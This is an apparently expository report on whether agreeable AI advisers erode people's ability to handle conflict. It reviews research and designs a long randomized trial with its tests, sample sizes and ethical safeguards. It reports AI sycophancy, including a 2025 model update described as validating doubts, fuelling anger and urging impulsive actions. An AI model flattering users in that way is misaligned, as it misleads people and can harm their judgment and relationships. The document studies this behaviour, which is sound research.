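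In 2002, Rose surveyed 608 US pupils between the third and ninth grades. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, especially in adolescence. A 2007 study by Rose and two colleagues followed 813 pupils for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships among both girls and boys, but worsening symptoms only among girls.

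The result for girls shows that support can feel good and do harm at the same time, which also seems to happen with agreeable AI. People therefore can't judge advice by satisfaction alone. A girl who feels closer to her friend after every conversation has no reason to suspect that the conversations are making her more anxious, and she will probably start another one. Her distress may then lead her to have more of them, since Rose's team also found that pupils with more symptoms went on to co-ruminate more.

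But Rose measured mood and friendship, and didn't test whether co-ruminating pupils became worse at handling conflict. There is a weak, indirect reason to doubt that they did. If years of co-ruminating seriously weakened conflict skills, girls, who do it more, should fall behind boys by late adolescence, and no such gap is well known. However, girls and boys differ in many other ways that affect how they learn to treat people, and girls might have become even better at handling conflict without the habit.

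A listener's responses can affect how people feel after talking about an upsetting experience. David Lee and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2020, in which people discussed such an experience by online chat. Some chat partners asked questions that led them to recount what had happened and how it had felt. Others prompted them to reconstrue the experience by stepping back and looking at the wider picture. People prompted to reconstrue the experience felt better afterwards than those prompted to recount it.

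In the case of the cancelled dinners, for example, a listener who asks "and what did she say then?" prompts the man to retell the story and leaves him just as hurt. One who asks how the friendship might look in a year, or what his friend had been hoping for that evening, gives him something else to think about. Both listeners can be warm without telling him that he was wrong, which matters because people in the short experiments tended to regard disagreeable chatbots as biased.

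Finkel's exercise for couples relies on a similar change of viewpoint, and in both cases the proven benefit is to people's feelings. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people who had been helped to step back could later do it on their own. People might learn the habit from a good listener, or they might come to depend on the listener to prompt them. The same uncertainty would apply to an AI assistant redesigned to ask broader questions, although it would at least stop going over the user's grievance with them.

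### What an AI removes

People on social media are still dealing with other people. If someone sends a friend a careless message, the friend can reply coldly, ignore it or show it to others, and the sender has to deal with that. This gives the sender practice at conflict, however clumsy. An AI assistant that agrees with the user provides no such practice, so the mostly reassuring findings on social media can't be assumed to apply to it.

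In the Dutch messaging study, teenagers seemed to benefit from messaging partly because they dealt with a variety of people, each with different expectations. A teenager who takes all her quarrels to one AI assistant deals with a single partner that adapts to her. If variety was what built the teenagers' skills, she misses that benefit.

Social media should have been more dangerous than AI advisers in one respect, because people spend more time on it. Steinsbekk and colleagues report that teenagers use it for almost four hours a day. Few people spend nearly that long asking an AI about their quarrels. If four hours a day didn't reduce the time that young people spent with friends, a few conversations a week are unlikely to do so. Any harm from an agreeable adviser would have to come mainly from what it tells people and which conversations it replaces.

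Friends, unlike assistants, have needs and limits. The colleague who hears about the dinners on Monday and Tuesday may ask on Wednesday whether the man has rung his friend yet. She may be tired, have a deadline or remember the time he cancelled on her. When her patience runs out, he learns something about how he comes across. Rose's pupils had friends like this, but the habit still harmed some of them. An assistant will discuss the quarrel as readily on the fiftieth evening as on the first.

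Friends also expect to talk about their own problems. Half of a long conversation may be about the other friend's mother or landlord, and the person who came to complain has to listen, work out how the friend feels and find something useful to say. Co-rumination therefore includes some practice at perspective-taking, even when the advice is poor. Someone who complains to an AI assistant about a friend doesn't have to do the same for the assistant, because it has no problems of its own to ask about.

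## The study that would test the claim

To find out whether relying on an agreeable AI adviser weakens people's ability to handle conflict, researchers would have to watch users handle a conflict without the adviser and compare them with similar people who had received different advice, or none, for a year or more. No known study has done this. One may be under way, since researchers often register a trial years before they publish it.

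### Testing perspective-taking

The best-developed tests measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's guess about another's thoughts or feelings matches what the other person reported. In *Change in Objective Measure of Empathic Accuracy Following Social Cognitive Training*, participants watched six videos of about two minutes each, in which people described an important event in their lives. As they watched, they moved a slider between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive" to show how they thought the speaker felt. The researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own.

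A long trial would need several versions of the test, because someone who remembers a video will do better the second time without having become more perceptive. *Dynamic Interactive Social Cognition Training in Virtual Reality (DiSCoVR)* describes parallel sets of videos, which researchers gave to different people in different orders.

Everyone responds to the same videos, but the speakers have no grievance against the viewer. In *Neural correlates of video game empathy training in adolescents*, teenagers watched young adults talk about events such as a grandparent's death or a win at sport. The slider also records only how good or bad the speaker felt, so it couldn't show whether the man understood that his friend minded the pattern more than the one dinner.

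Another version of the test uses people who know each other. In *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions*, one spouse sought support from the other. The spouse seeking support then wrote down what they had been thinking and feeling, and the other wrote down what they believed those thoughts and feelings were. Five judges scored each pair of entries as essentially different (0), somewhat similar (1) or essentially the same (2).

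Researchers could do the same after a recorded quarrel. That would be closer to the skill in question, but the man's score would depend partly on his friend, since some people hide their feelings well and old friends are easier to read than new ones. Using both tests would be safest.

Self-ratings and performance can move in opposite directions, although questionnaires are cheaper and *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others’ Feelings?* notes that many studies use them as a stand-in for ability. In *Not As Good as You Think?*, people who generally felt more positive emotion rated their own empathy higher but did worse on an empathic accuracy test. An assistant that makes people feel good about themselves could plausibly also raise their self-ratings while lowering their accuracy.

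### Testing responses to criticism, and repair

Tests of how people take criticism are less developed. The Harvard psychologist Jill Hooley and her colleagues scanned people's brains while playing them recordings of their own mothers criticising them. The recordings hurt much as real criticism does, but a brain scan can't show whether someone later uses what is valid in the criticism.

A trial could instead have a trained actor criticise something the participant has just done, such as planning a weekend away for the two of them. Some of the scripted comments would be unfair and others fair, for example that the participant never asked what the actor could afford. Observers would score whether the participant withdrew, attacked the actor or dismissed the comments, and whether they changed the plan in response to only the fair ones. Without the unfair comments, someone who gives in to all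 criticism would get a perfect score. The main weakness is that most people find it easier to stay polite with a stranger than with someone close to them.

Recorded conflict discussions test several skills together. Psychologists such as John Gottman and Robert Levenson have asked couples to talk about a real disagreement for 15 minutes on camera, and trained coders then score behaviour such as contempt, defensiveness and affection. The method is slow and expensive, and people may behave better on camera. Each person's behaviour also depends on the other's, so the man may look less skilful without having changed if his friend has grown angrier over the year. Using an actor with a scripted grievance would remove that problem, as having a researcher play a role did in the Rehearsal trial, but the discussion would be somewhat less realistic.

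Coders could score repair by noting whether an apology admits responsibility, recognises the hurt and offers something specific. The person who received the apology could say whether it helped. Repair also includes changing one's behaviour, so researchers should ask that person a month later whether the behaviour has changed.

Friends and partners can report on what happens over months, which a laboratory visit can't capture. A friend who dislikes AI may judge a participant's social skills harshly because of it, so researchers shouldn't tell friends which kind of assistant the participant has. Researchers will also lose some reports when friendships end, which is when a report would be most informative.

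The Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire, which Duane Buhrmester and colleagues published in 1988, takes only a few minutes. Participants use its 40 items to rate how well they handle situations in five areas, including managing conflict and telling others that they have done something upsetting. Another person can also rate the participant. When Buhrmester's team compared students' ratings of themselves with their roommates' ratings of them, the two agreed only moderately. In a trial of flattering advice, a friend's ratings would be more useful than the participant's own, because flattery could change how participants rate themselves.

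### What people can do and what they choose to do

A poor score on any of these tests could reflect low ability or low effort. In a 2001 study of empathic accuracy by Kristi Klein and Sara Hodges, women outscored men under some conditions. When the researchers paid participants for accurate answers, both sexes did better and the gap disappeared, so the men had evidently been able to do the task.

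A trial should therefore test each skill twice, first without instructions and then with participants asked and paid to do their best.

| Skill | What people choose to do | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | Describe a recent quarrel; coders count unprompted mentions of the other person's view | Guess another person's thoughts, with payment for accuracy |
| Tolerating criticism | Respond to an actor's unexpected comments | Find and use whatever is fair in the comments |
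| Repair | Report in a diary whether they tried to make up after real quarrels | Make the best apology they can to an actor |

The order matters, because asking people to consider the other side shows them what the researchers are looking for.

### The trial, step by step

1. Recruit people who already ask AI about personal matters, with separate samples of adults over 30 and young people.
2. Test everyone's conflict skills without AI.
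3. Randomly give each person an everyday assistant that is agreeable, neutral or constructively challenging, or place them in a group that gets no personal advice from AI.
4. Log conversations for 12 to 24 months, with permission, and ask each month about recent quarrels and whom the person talked to about them.
5. Take AI away from all four groups for four weeks, and test everyone at the start and end of that period.

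Recruiting existing users makes sense because people may respond differently to advice they didn't seek. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a paper on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, makes this point in its title but also reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

To create the three styles, researchers could adapt the method from a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who gave one model different hidden instructions while keeping tone and format the same. To make the model challenging, they inserted an invented exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. In a longer trial, the styles should differ only in personal advice, because many people would stop using a challenging assistant if it also argued about recipes and spreadsheets.

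Even then, users help to shape what they hear. The man could press a neutral assistant until it agreed that his friend was being unfair. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) therefore separates the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another from the effect of the quality the system is meant to produce, such as civility or, here, agreement. Random assignment directly measures the first effect, which a developer needs to know when choosing a design. Researchers could use the logs to measure how much agreement each person heard, but comparing people by that amount would bring back the differences between them that random assignment had removed.

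### The group without AI advice

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that a study can include a group without AI, at least briefly. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

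Over the two weeks, the group that gave up AI for longer became slightly less lonely than the other group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and had more in-person contact (by 0.18). In written answers, about 8 per cent of those who gave it up for 14 days mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

This is better evidence of displacement than the longer chatbot trials, because most of those compared one AI with another. But Zhao's participants knew what they had given up and reported on their own social lives, so some may have seen more improvement because they expected it. They also used AI mostly for practical tasks. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships and personal reflection, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of agreeable advice.

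Keeping people away from AI for a year would be much harder. Even with an $80 bonus for full compliance, 81 per cent of those in the two-week group who finished Zhao's study complied fully. A long trial could restrict people less by giving the fourth group an assistant that helps with work but declines to advise on quarrels. Some people would still ask another assistant on their phones, and a monthly question about this would identify only those willing to admit it.

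In the last four weeks, nobody has AI, so researchers could check whether any deficit lasts. Like the Polish doctors, someone who has just lost an assistant may only be out of the habit of working without it. Researchers could therefore test people on the first day of this period and again four weeks later. They should score the first attempt on each occasion separately, since people relearn quickly.

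### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the tests measure people's best efforts unless it says otherwise.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Adults with the agreeable assistant fall below their starting scores and stay below the group without AI advice after four weeks | Skill decay |
| Young people improve in every group, but those with the agreeable assistant improve less and remain behind | Failure to acquire |
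| Best efforts are equal, but people with the agreeable assistant less often consider the other side or try to make up | Lower willingness |
| A gap on the first day has closed after four weeks | A lapsed habit or quick relearning, not lasting erosion |
| People with the agreeable assistant score below the challenging group but level with the group without AI advice | The challenging assistant taught something; the agreeable one did no detectable harm |
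| All groups are level in both kinds of test, with narrow confidence intervals | No effect large enough to matter |

Without the group that gets no AI advice, researchers could mistake the fifth result for skill erosion.

For young people, a gap after four weeks would show only that they were behind at that point. Researchers would have to test them again a year or two later to learn whether they caught up.

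### How many people the trial would need

The number depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. A d of 0.2 requires 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 people per group. Halving d to 0.1, about the size of the loss in the earlier illustration for adults, quadruples that number to 1,568.

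Testing people beforehand reduces the number, because much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that existed at the start. If the first and last scores have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply n by 1 − r². Dropout increases the number, so they divide by the share of people they expect to keep. With a correlation of 0.6 and 30 per cent dropout, the figures are:

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
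|---|---|---|
| Basic number per group | 392 | 1,568 |
| After adjusting for baseline scores (× 0.64) | 251 | 1,004 |
| After allowing for dropout (÷ 0.7) | 359 | 1,434 |
| Total for four groups | 1,436 | 5,736 |

A dropout rate of 30 per cent may be optimistic. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16 per cent of their AI users in three weeks, and Zhang and colleagues lost 63 per cent of their Character.AI users in about a year. With 63 per cent dropout, the trial would need roughly 10,800 people to detect an effect of d = 0.1.

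Unreliable tests also make an effect harder to detect. The observed d is the true d multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. A common empathy questionnaire has a reliability of 0.61 to 0.81 over about two months, according to *Neural correlates of video game empathy training in adolescents*. At a reliability of 0.7, a true d of 0.2 would appear as about 0.17, and the basic number of participants needed in each group would rise from 392 to 560.

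Comparing the agreeable assistant with each of the other three groups requires three tests, which increases the risk of a false positive. A standard correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample size by a third, to about 7,600 people for an effect size (d) of 0.1 with 30 per cent dropout. The young people would need a separate sample.

Cost would be a serious obstacle. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. At that rate, paying the roughly 4,000 people still in the larger trial to go without AI for four weeks would cost about $640,000, not including the cost of coding conversations.

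Researchers could run a smaller trial by recruiting people who ask AI for advice about several quarrels a week. If the harm grows with use, it should be larger and easier to detect in this group. The result wouldn't describe the average user, but the concern is mainly about heavy users.

If the trial found no difference, the strength of that evidence would depend on the number of participants. With about 1,000 people per group at the end, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend roughly 0.07 standard deviations either way, before the correction for three comparisons. An estimate of zero would then make a loss of 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. A trial with 100 people per group would be too small to support that conclusion.

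### Following people who choose for themselves

Researchers can't randomly decide who turns to AI after a divorce or grows up with it from the age of 12. For such questions they use panel studies, in which they survey the same people repeatedly. The traditional analysis is the cross-lagged model, which predicts each person's skill at one survey from their skill and AI use at the previous one:

skill now = a × earlier skill + b × earlier AI use + error

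If b is negative, people who used AI more had lower skill at the next survey than expected from their earlier skill. A second equation predicts AI use in the same way, to test whether people with poor skills turn to AI more.

In 2015, Ellen Hamaker and two colleagues showed why that result can mislead. Suppose one teenage girl usually discusses ten quarrels a month with AI and scores around 40 on a skill test, while another discusses one and scores around 60. Their scores vary a little from survey to survey, but their usual levels never change. A single earlier score is therefore an imperfect guide to a girl's usual level, and her AI use provides more information about it. So the model produces a negative b even though AI hasn't affected either girl's skill.

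Hamaker's team split each score into the person's usual level and the departure from it on that occasion, then applied the equations only to the departures:

departure in skill now = a × earlier departure in skill + b × earlier departure in AI use + error

Now b shows whether a girl scored below her usual level after using AI more than she usually does. Steinsbekk's team made this kind of comparison in the Norwegian social media study. It requires at least three surveys, and Zhang and colleagues had only two.

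The method removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as temperament or a difficult childhood, but changes in a person's life can still bias the results. If a girl's best friend moves away, for example, she may both ask AI for more advice and get less practice at making up after arguments. Surveys six months apart may also show almost nothing if harm takes three years to build up, and a girl who relied heavily on AI throughout would have few departures from her usual level of use to analyse.

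Denton and colleagues add that panel studies and repeated diaries are hard to run on a large scale, and that researchers struggle to trace outcomes to a particular behaviour of the model. A panel could link AI use to weaker skill at handling conflict without showing whether the AI's agreeableness was the cause.

### When companies change the assistant

A sudden change to a product can act as a natural experiment, because users didn't choose it. The clearest change in agreeableness came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

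The episode is of little use for studying skills, though, because it was short. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday started a rollback, which took about a day. Someone who discussed three quarrels a week with ChatGPT would have discussed about two in that time. The update also went to users generally, which left no obvious comparison group.

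A longer-lasting change followed in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that users complained and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. People who liked GPT-4o's manner could then pay to keep it, so its remaining users may have wanted different things from an adviser than other users did.

Researchers could also compare Character.AI users just below 18 with users just above it, because on 25 November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. But the younger group would regain access within months, and 14-year-olds, who lost it for years, have no peers of the same age who officially kept it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) also notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age.

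Researchers have used such events to study distress. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examined users' mourning and mental health after Replika removed erotic roleplay. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, listed 30 changes to AI companions, including the GPT-4o update and Character.AI's age limit, and analysed 19 of them using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. They estimated the trend in each community's language over the 90 days before a change, then looked for a jump when it took effect. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent. Posts about losing a companion can't show whether the writer can apologise to a friend, and the analysis stopped after 14 days.

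*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a related method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-users from the change among people who took up an AI companion. The method depends on both groups having followed the same trend beforehand, and the researchers found no systematic divergence between them. But a break-up in the week someone downloads the app could affect that person without showing up in the earlier trend.

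AI companies are in a better position to run the experiment. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares a small number of users who get the new version with users who don't, and looks at thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The sycophantic update seemed to do well by those measures, which is why OpenAI released it. A company could run most of the trial described here by giving consenting users one of two styles of personal advice for a year and letting outside researchers test the users' conflict skills.

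### Teenagers and other people at risk

The trial would be most informative with 14-year-olds, but it would be wrong to give them an assistant designed to flatter them for two years to see whether it stunts their social development. Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use an agreeable assistant and randomly offer half of them a more balanced one. Each teenager and a parent would have to consent, and an independent board would need the power to stop the trial early.

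Taking AI away carries risks too. According to one account of age restrictions in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), many teenagers use companion apps for comfort and to get through hard moments. A group without AI advice would therefore need another source of help, such as a counsellor. But a counsellor would change the comparison, because counsellors also teach people how to handle conflict.

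In some conflicts, any of the experimental styles could do harm. If a woman describes a partner who frightens her, an agreeable assistant might accept her excuses for him, and a challenging one might press her to consider his point of view. All the assistants would therefore need to respond the same way to signs of abuse or self-harm.

The logs would also contain private details about the man's friend, who never agreed to take part. To protect the friend's privacy, researchers could keep only counts, such as how many quarrels the man mentioned and how often the assistant took his side.

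Ending the trial also needs care. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that some users whose AI relationships ended reported grief comparable to losing a person. Expressions of loneliness jumped more in the events Do and colleagues analysed when companies gave users no practical help with the change. Participants should know the date of the AI-free period from the start and be able to keep copies of their conversations. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a four-day study of 11 people giving up AI, the researchers told participants in advance that they could quit at any time if they felt unable to continue. The same rule should apply here, even though the trial would lose some data.

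### Models that change and people who leave

Keeping an AI model unchanged for two years would be difficult. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and announced that developers would lose access from February 2026. Ibrahim's team was still using a date-stamped version of GPT-4o for studies that ran until April, so the cut-off evidently didn't affect every version at once, but researchers starting a trial in 2025 could not have counted on continued access.

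Researchers could avoid the problem by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, but participants would then have an ageing assistant while their friends had better ones, and many would switch. Letting the model change while keeping the style constant would be more practical. Each month, researchers could describe the same disputes to every assistant from both sides, as Klem and Peters did, and adjust the instructions of any assistant that had begun to agree more or less often.

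Dropout could do more damage than any of this. Suppose that one in ten users of the agreeable assistant loses a full standard deviation of skill and the others lose nothing. The average loss is then

0.1 × 1 = 0.1 standard deviations

If half of the people who were harmed leave the trial and everyone else stays, 5 of the remaining 95 people in every 100 have been harmed, and the average falls to

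5 / 95 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

The trial would miss nearly half the harm and would need almost four times as many people to detect the rest. Zhao's and Ibrahim's teams both corrected for missing data by assuming that people who dropped out would have scored like those who stayed and had given similar answers earlier. That assumption fails if people drop out because they have fallen out with the friend who was supposed to join them for the final test.

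Payment can also affect who drops out. In Zhao's study, 86 per cent of the two-week group finished, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, probably in part because the two-week group's bonus was $80 and the one-day group's was $5.71. A long trial should pay every group equally and offer the final test to everyone who started, including people who stopped using their assigned assistant in the first month. For people who won't come back, a short report from a friend or relative is better than no data, but researchers would need to collect contact details and everyone's permission at the start.
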